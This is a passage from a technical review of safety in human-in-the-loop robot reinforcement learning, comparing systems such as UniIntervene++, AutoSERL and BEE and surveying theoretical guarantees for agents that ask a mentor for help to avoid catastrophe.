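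With UniIntervene++, experts controlled only 0.77% of training steps, and the robot succeeded in 269 of 300 test episodes, compared with 251 for HIL-SERL. But the robot received help on 56% of training steps, almost all of it from two programs. When the developers removed one of them, a program of prepared movements, success fell to zero on both tasks they tried. Much of the expert's work has therefore moved to the engineers who write and test that program, and the 0.77% doesn't include their time.

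AutoSERL, from Liu et al., replaces live corrections with rules based on one demonstration. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from a moving section of the demonstrated path, a program brings it back, unless that would mean going backwards. If the gripper stays stuck near the object for 20 steps, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten corrections, both mechanisms switch off permanently.

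Liu et al. tested AutoSERL on inserting a plug and a USB connector, hanging up three objects and opening a drawer. It reached 50 successes out of 50 on every task after 8 to 45 minutes of training. HIL-SERL needed 6 to 70 minutes and started from 20 demonstrations instead of one. Both ranges use the shortest training time that produced a perfect score on each task, so luck may have helped. A person still had to label whether each training episode succeeded.

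AutoSERL did less well on the five tasks in the UniIntervene++ study, where it succeeded in 74% of test episodes and a person had to control 14% of the training steps. In one case, the gripper closed without picking up a ring. AutoSERL brought the gripper back to the demonstrated path but did not reopen it, and the robot carried on without the ring.

The rule for switching off the corrections is also doubtful on safety grounds. Liu et al. rely on the demonstration to keep the robot away from obstacles, because the expert recorded it at a safe distance. After a single sufficiently independent success, the corrections stop and nothing keeps the robot on that path. In the plug task, its final route took 54 steps instead of the demonstration's 99. A shorter route is more efficient but could pass closer to an obstacle. However, the drawer-opening policy eventually got worse when the corrections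 never stopped.

### When the expert's corrections vary

Experts may correct some parts of a movement consistently and others haphazardly. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, start with a vision-language-action model that proposes each movement, and train a second model to predict how the expert would correct it. For each component i of the action, such as the angle of one joint, this model predicts the corrected value âᵢ and the spread of the expert's corrections, σᵢ. The robot's policy then learns to earn reward while keeping

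ρ = average of (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ²

below a limit. When the robot charged a phone, the expert's corrections to one joint varied about three times as much as those to another. The same deviation therefore counted about nine times as much on the more consistent joint.

Zhao and colleagues trained a robot on 90 episodes per task, including about 20 recorded in advance with human corrections. Its success rate in tests rose from 90% to 100% for plugging in a phone, from 0% to 85% for hanging up a packet of snacks, and from 37% to 90% for aligning a cloth. Experts controlled 12%, 17% and 65% of the training steps on these tasks, respectively. Before this training, the model had already learned from 200 to 900 demonstrations per task, so the total human effort was far greater than the 90 episodes suggest.

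SiLRI, which Zhao and colleagues used as a comparison, also relaxes imitation where the expert's corrections are uncertain, but applies one limit to the whole action. When they replaced BEE's separate limits with a single one, the robot did equally well at charging the phone but much worse at hanging the snacks. SiLRI never succeeded at the snack task, even though the expert controlled over 90% of its training steps. This is weak evidence against SiLRI, because it had to learn the task from scratch in 90 episodes.

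Corrections can vary widely and still be reliable. Suppose an expert avoids a glass by steering left half the time and right the other half. BEE's correction model has a single average for each component, so in that state it may predict a correction that goes straight into the glass. The large spread also loosens the limit in this dangerous state.

The table compares the four systems on physical robots. Human control is the share of training steps on which an expert steered the robot.

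| System | Tasks | Human control | Tests per task | Average success | HIL-SERL in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniIntervene | 5 | 14.6% | 20 | 88% | 81%, with 34.3% human control |
| UniIntervene++ | 5 | 0.77% | 60 | 90% | 84%, with 54% human control |
| AutoSERL | 6 | No live corrections | 50 | 100% | 100%, after up to twice as long or more |
| BEE | 3 | 31.5% | 60 | 92% | 0% on one task, with over 90% human control |

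### A successful robot can still cause damage

The papers on these four systems report task success and human effort, but they don't count collisions, excessive force or emergency stops, so they don't measure residual risk. A robot can fail a task without causing damage, or complete it and still scratch or crack a part. UniIntervene++ failed 31 of 300 test episodes, and any number of those failures could have involved damage, as could some of the 269 successes.

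Iavorskaia and colleagues provide a rare measurement of the difference between completing a task and completing it without risking damage. In one of their tasks, a robot had to fit a ventilation lid into an opening by inserting one edge and then the other. They counted pushing the lid straight through as a failure because it could damage the parts. A robot trained with HIL-SERL inserted the lid in every test, but it pushed the lid straight through in 16% of them, so its success rate was 84%.

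Res-HIL followed the correct order every time. It builds on a policy that imitates careful demonstrations, and its training discourages large departures from that policy. HIL-SERL was faster, averaging 2.0 seconds per successful insertion compared with 6.0 for Res-HIL. Discounting encourages speed. Iavorskaia and colleagues used γ = 0.97 and seven actions a second, so at the start of an attempt, a success after two seconds is worth 0.65 of its full reward and a success after six seconds is worth 0.28. If the reward doesn't distinguish careful insertions from forced ones, training favors whichever is quicker.

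A success criterion can rule out some kinds of harm. In UniIntervene's eggplant task, the robot succeeded only if it left the surrounding objects undisturbed. But this works only if someone notices the harm. Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026) found in *HiL-ResRL* that a camera could miss that a plug wasn't fully in its socket, so they asked a person to judge success. Excessive force can be just as hard to see, and a classifier that learns from images may reward it.

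The human-control figures have a similar problem because they combine interventions that prevent damage with ones that save time by moving the robot to a place where it can learn something useful. In Res-HIL, the expert was told to intervene when a movement was likely to cause failure, damage or a departure from the task that the robot could not recover from, and every intervention counts the same whatever the reason.

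Most interventions probably save time. By targeting stalls, UniIntervene cut human control by more than half compared with HIL-SERL. In UniIntervene++, the remaining takeovers occurred mainly early in training, when the robot might enter an unsafe state. Its ring-transfer task took 131 minutes of training, and an expert controlled 0.30% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. Those seconds could matter more for safety than an hour of routine steering, but someone has to stay ready to take over for more than two hours with almost nothing to do.

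The rate of intervention can fall because the robot becomes safer, because a program takes over routine corrections, or because the expert stops noticing danger. To tell these apart, researchers would need to record why each intervention happened and any damage that occurred without an intervention.

HiL-ResRL partly separates the two kinds. It scales down the expert's correction and adds it to the movement chosen by a fixed base policy, rather than replacing that movement. This makes small adjustments easy, but they may not cancel a large movement in the wrong direction, so the expert can also end the episode with an emergency reset, which labels it a failure. Even a count of these resets would overstate the danger, because experts also use them when the robot is safe but hopelessly stuck.

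Force readings would help, and some of these robots already collect them. AutoSERL's policies receive force measurements as input, and the scheduler in UniIntervene++ uses summaries of them. Reporting the highest force in each episode would take no extra human time. It could show whether a robot was learning to push harder as it got faster, though it would not reveal every kind of damage.

### What force limits and small workspaces contribute

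Part of the safety in these experiments comes from engineering that does not depend on feedback. For tasks that involve contact, HIL-SERL uses an impedance controller, which makes the arm behave like a damped spring. In its basic form, the force on the gripper is

F = K(x* − x) − Dv,

where x is the gripper's position, x* is its target, v is its velocity, K is the stiffness of the spring and D is the damping. The policy moves the target. If the gripper is pressing on a table and the target moves down into the table, the spring stretches and the force grows.

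HIL-SERL prevents this force from growing indefinitely by limiting how far the target can be from the gripper. With a stiffness of K and a maximum distance of Δ, a stationary gripper can't press harder than KΔ. For example, a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a distance of 1 cm give a limit of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. The limit applies from the first random action, even in situations the expert never saw, and doesn't depend on anyone recognising the danger.

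But 10 newtons might crack a thin lid even if it doesn't damage a plug. The formula is also for a stationary gripper, and a fast-moving arm can hit something with more force than the formula gives. For tasks such as whipping out a Jenga block, HIL-SERL commands forces directly to accelerate the arm, so the limit on the spring's stretch doesn't provide the same protection.

A restricted workspace limits what the robot can reach. In AutoSERL's insertion tasks, the gripper could move 3 cm from its starting position in each horizontal direction, 16 cm down and 1 cm up. It could rotate only about half a degree either way. A bystander's hand outside that space is safe from the gripper, however badly the policy behaves. The plug and the socket have to be inside the workspace, so the restriction can't protect them.

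These restrictions also make learning easier, because a plug that can barely tilt is hard to misalign, but they were not enough by themselves. After eight minutes of training, SERL, the version without live corrections, inserted the plug in none of 50 tests, while AutoSERL inserted it in all 50. The comparison shows that the corrections helped the robot learn. Liu et al. did not count damage under either method, so it doesn't show whether the corrections made training safer than the engineering limits alone did.

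## What can be proved about asking a mentor for help

The experiments so far don't show how safe an agent can be in principle if it must eventually manage with little help. Several theorists have studied this question for catastrophes in the strict sense of irreparable harm. They usually call the expert a mentor. The agent can ask the mentor what to do, but nobody watches the agent between questions.

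Most guarantees in learning theory are of little use in safety-critical settings, because they limit an agent's average loss per step and assume that the agent can recover from every mistake. By that standard, an agent with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal crash at each step looks excellent, although it is almost certain to crash within a million steps.

### A product of survival probabilities

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that makes T decisions. At step t, it observes an input x_t, such as the traffic around a car. It then either chooses an action y_t itself or queries the mentor and takes the mentor's action. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout is therefore the product

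μ_1(x_1, y_1) × μ_2(x_2, y_2) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T).

The agent never observes these payoffs, since in real life people see whether a car crashed, not how likely it was to crash. It learns only from the mentor's answers. The mentor follows a fixed policy π^m, and the agent's regret is

R_T = ∏ μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t),

where ∏ means multiplying over all T steps. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.99 and the agent does so with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04.

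Plaut and colleagues want the expected regret to approach zero as T grows, even in the worst case. They also want the number of queries to be sublinear, which means that the share of steps with a query approaches zero. An agent that makes √T queries meets this condition, with 1,000 queries in a million steps and 10,000 in 100 million, but an agent that asks at every tenth step does not.

The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to more than one situation. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that copying what the mentor did in a similar case is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. For any two inputs x and x′,

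|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant. Suppose the input is the gap to the car in front and L is 0.001 per metre. If the mentor braked at 20 metres, an agent that brakes at 21 metres has at most a 0.001 lower chance of avoiding catastrophe than if it did what the mentor would do there.

### Why a vanishing share of queries can fail

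Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's number of queries grows sublinearly in the number of time steps T, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1 as T grows. This means that in the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof uses inputs spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into f equal regions. A coin flip for each region decides which of two actions is safe there. The safe action has a payoff of 1, while the other action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the region and falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one region to the next without violating the assumption of local generalization. A query in one region therefore gives no information about any other.

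Suppose L = 1 and there are 10,000 regions, a million steps and 1,000 queries. The agent can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 regions. About 900,000 steps fall in the other regions, where it guesses wrong about half the time. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but 450,000 wrong guesses reduce the agent's chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000.

The number of regions has to lie between the number of queries and the number of steps. With 1,000 regions, the agent could ask once in each. With a million regions, each wrong guess would do so little harm that the agent would survive about 88% of the time. If the number of queries is sublinear in the number of steps, we can always choose a number of regions that grows faster than the queries but more slowly than the steps.

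The result holds even if the agent knows L and every input in advance. But it relies on a mentor whose policy becomes more complex as T increases, because each new region needs its own coin flip. A real mentor's policy doesn't become more complex just because the agent works longer.

### When an agent can learn the mentor's policy

The positive result applies when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign every possible combination of two actions. An example is the class of policies that brake whenever the gap to the next car is below some threshold. At any one gap, some of these policies brake and others don't, but none brakes at 30 metres and not at 20, so d is 1.

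A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, Plaut and colleagues require a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite. Braking thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension because an adversary can keep choosing gaps closer and closer to the threshold.

The algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight and repeats three steps:

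1. With probability p, it queries the mentor and reduces the weight of each policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks at the action the policy proposes.
3. It takes that action only if the mentor took the same action in a recorded case within distance r. If there is no such case, it queries the mentor and records the answer.

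The last step is stricter than a novelty test like ThriftyDAgger's. Even in a familiar scene, the agent asks for help if the mentor never took the agent's planned action in a similar case.

The random queries limit M, the number of steps on which the proposed action differs from the mentor's. Under local generalization, the distance check limits the harm from each of these steps to L × r, so total regret is at most M × L × r. The agent needs no information about what the danger is, because it uses only the mentor's actions. The guarantee therefore covers every danger for which local generalization holds, whereas a learned safety cost covers only the dangers that someone has labelled.

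Let n be the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. With the settings that Plaut and colleagues choose, and ignoring constants and logarithms, regret scales as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and queries as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For T = 1,000,000, these leading powers give:

| Dimensions | Random query probability, p | Distance that counts as similar, r | Steps with a wrong proposal, M | Queries | Regret |
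|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.019 | 7 | 370,000 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 2 | 720,000 | 0.52 |

These figures show how the bounds scale and do not predict performance. The full bounds include factors for the complexity of the policy class, the concentration of the inputs and the size of the input space. The size factor is D^n, where D is the largest distance between two inputs and n is the number of dimensions. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, D^n is 100,000, so the full query bound for a million-step run is far above the number of steps and guarantees nothing.

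Similar cases become scarce as the number of dimensions grows. Covering a line of length 1 takes ten boxes with sides of 0.1, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 1 takes 10 billion. The algorithm has to accept more distant cases as similar, which makes each mistake more dangerous, and it has to ask for help more often to make fewer mistakes. In ten dimensions, the leading power of the query rate falls to 10% only when T reaches 10^42.

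For one-dimensional inputs, Plaut and colleagues also give an algorithm whose bounds have no hidden constants. It divides the line into intervals of length 1/g and queries the mentor the first time an input lands in each one. It copies that answer for later inputs in the interval, but once the interval has received T/g inputs, it splits the interval in half. It then queries again only if an input lands in the half with no recorded answer. If the mentor's policy divides the line into at most K stretches with one action each, the algorithm makes at most (D + 4)g queries and has regret of at most 2LKT/g².

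A braking threshold has two stretches, so K = 2. If the gaps are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and L = 1, T = 1,000,000 and g = 20,000, the agent makes at most 100,000 queries and its regret is at most 0.01. These bounds hold even if an adversary picks the gaps, but they cover a car that only has to decide when to brake.

### When actions change the future

The first model compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. If the agent drives onto a frozen lake, the model compares the agent's next action with what the mentor would do on the ice. The mentor would never have left the road, but the regret does not include that difference.

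*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) removes this limitation. It defines regret as the difference between the expected total rewards of the mentor and the agent when both start from the same state and then act separately. It illustrates the difficulty with a choice called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to know which is which, so it has to guess if it can't ask for help.

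In this version, local generalization applies to the agent's next state. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a similar state, the probability that the next state falls in any given set changes by at most L times the distance between the current state and the similar one.

The proof reuses the earlier guarantee. Let R be a bound on the agent's total loss of safety compared with the mentor. Because the agent never sees payoffs, the bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, so Plaut and colleagues can choose payoffs that represent the probability of moving into good states. They show that if each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most R per step on average by drifting into worse states than the mentor's, or TR over T steps. It loses at most another R by choosing worse actions in the states it does reach, so its total regret is at most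 (T + 1)R.

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent's average reward per step can approach the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero, even though some actions are irreversible. They believe this is the first such guarantee that allows infinitely many possible states. The agent learns by imitating the mentor and never observes its reward, so the theorem is no reason to expect the agent to do better than the mentor.

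Both the queries and the total regret now scale as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). At a million steps, this is about 32,000 in one dimension and 530,000 in ten. The algorithm balances asking against risk differently from the earlier one, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table. A regret of 32,000 is about 3% of the maximum possible reward. An agent could have this regret by doing slightly worse than the mentor in every run, or by matching the mentor in 97% of runs and falling into "Hell" at the first step in the other 3%.

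### Bayesian agents that ask for help

Earlier proposals start with a list of possible worlds instead of a measure of similarity. The agent gives each world a probability and uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities from experience.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing how the world responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. The agent repeatedly samples a hypothesis according to its probability and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, the agent checks whether any hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the mentor would never take that action. If one does, the agent lets the mentor choose instead.

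Kosoy's result assumes a mentor who never takes an action that destroys long-term value and who, in every state, has at least a small chance of taking the best action. Given such a mentor, the agent can eventually do nearly as well as possible, not just as well as the mentor, who may seldom act optimally.

The agent also asks less often. With a discount factor of γ, it looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps. For a horizon of a million steps, the leading powers of the horizon give bounds of 32 queries and a regret of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But both bounds contain the factor N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, this factor is 32, which raises the regret bound to 1, the worst possible value. A list of hypotheses long enough to include an accurate description of city traffic would need a vastly longer horizon to bring the regret bound below 1.

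The requirement that the mentor never errs also matters, because even a harmless error can mislead the agent. Suppose the mentor overtakes on a blind bend and happens to meet nobody. Under the true hypothesis, overtaking there is dangerous, so a safe mentor would never do it. Because the agent assumes the mentor is safe, it gives the true hypothesis a probability of zero, and may later conclude that overtaking on blind bends is safe.

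Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of possible worlds, as long as it is countable and includes the real one. Their agent selects worlds from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then follows the policy whose worst case across those worlds is best.

For example, suppose β is 95% and three worlds with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 16% together exceed that threshold. Overtaking has values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in these worlds, and staying behind has values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Overtaking is better on average, but its worst case is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for staying behind, so the pessimistic agent stays behind.

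Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it better options. At each step, it samples one possible world and one possible description of the mentor, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks for help if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. In the example, if the sampled mentor would achieve 0.9 and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent asks with 20% probability.

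Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before. This holds for any event within a broad class that the designers choose, and they don't have to label which events in it are dangerous.

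The guarantee covers only the first occurrence of an event, so once the mentor has caused it, even by accident, the agent may cause it again. The performance result compares the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's current situation, so it doesn't count earlier irreparable errors against the agent. Plaut and colleagues point out this limitation for this kind of guarantee.

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the general method is intractable, because no computer can update probabilities over so many worlds. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) examines under what conditions a learned approximation would still ask for help at the right times. It considers Golden Handcuffs, a 2026 proposal by Ebtekar and Cohen in which the agent allows for the possibility of very negative rewards and hands control to a mentor when even its best plan has a low expected value.

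Let W be the width of the range of possible returns, b a bound on the error in the agent's predictions, and ζ the error in its planning. The approximate agent makes the same decision as the ideal one if the ideal plan's value is more than

Wb + ζ

from the threshold for asking. If returns run from −99 to 1 and b is 0.001, prediction error alone requires a margin of 0.1. If they run from −9,999 to 1, it requires a margin of 10. The more severe the penalties the agent allows for, the more accurate its predictions have to be.

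### How safe and how predictable the mentor is

All of these results depend on the quality of the mentor. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor's own record, so low regret is meaningless if the mentor is dangerous. The person who drove alone for 30,000 steps in the PVP experiments had 39 violations. If each had been a catastrophe, a mentor with that record would survive 1,000 steps only 27% of the time and would almost never survive a million, and an agent with zero regret would do no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

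A mentor doesn't have to notice the agent's mistakes, unlike HACO's co-driver, whose missed interventions determine the risk. Cohen and Hutter observe that people may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out. Asking "what would you do here?" relies on the mentor's skill, whereas supervision also relies on the mentor understanding a plan that may be unlike any a human would make.

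The mentor's policy must also belong to the known class. Nobody has a list of policies that is sure to contain a particular human driver's, and people don't always do the same thing in the same situation. A broader class is more likely to include the mentor's policy, but the regret bound grows in proportion to the class's VC dimension. In one dimension at a million steps, the leading power is 0.01, and multiplying it by a VC dimension of 100 gives 1.

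A small mismatch between the policy class and the mentor is tolerable over a limited number of steps. Suppose the best policy in the class disagrees with the mentor on 0.1% of a million steps. The distance check limits the harm from each of these 1,000 mistakes, so with L = 1 and the one-dimensional settings in the table, they add at most 0.1 to the regret. With 1% disagreement, the bound becomes useless.

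### What counts as a similar case

Local generalization rules out abrupt changes in danger. Where the mentor switches from one action to another, both must be almost equally safe. That is plausible when choosing a braking distance, but not at a traffic light, unless the similarity measure treats red and green as very different. Plaut and colleagues give the example of X-ray spots measuring 3 mm and 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to treat these two spots as very different too.

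Without the assumption, safe learning is impossible even with a very simple mentor. Suppose one action is safe everywhere except in one of 10,000 regions, where only the other action is safe, and a single mistake is fatal. An agent with 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of never asking in the exceptional region. In a million steps, it will visit that region about 100 times. If it takes the usual action there, it fails on the first visit. If it tries the other action in a region where it has never asked, that region is almost certainly an ordinary one, where the other action is fatal.

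The agent doesn't need to know L or the details of the similarity measure, but it needs accurate distances to earlier cases. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which does not exist. If distance is based on camera pixels, an empty road and the same road with a child in the distance might come out almost identical. The agent would then copy the answer for the empty road without asking, and the proof would not cover the result.

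### Whether there is time to ask

In the models, the agent waits without risk for an answer before acting. At ten decisions a second, a million steps last about 28 hours, so the braking agent's limit of 100,000 queries allows an average of one question a second. If the mentor took 0.8 seconds to answer each question, as the expert did in Pong, answering them all would take 22 hours, only about six hours less than watching the whole drive.

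The mentor must also stay available after the agent has learned, because in the algorithm behind the table, the probability of a random query is the same at the last step as at the first. The query rate is lower in longer runs only because the agent uses a lower probability from the start. Recorded demonstrations could provide many of the answers in advance, and Plaut and colleagues expect these demonstrations to improve the bounds substantially.

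If no mentor is available, the agent may be able to abstain from acting. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that abstains on unfamiliar inputs and experiments only where it is sure that a mistake would not be catastrophic. When inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, the agent's average regret per round approaches zero, though the regret bound also worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn. The method also requires that abstaining be safe, which is true for a program that can leave a difficult X-ray to a doctor but not for a moving car.
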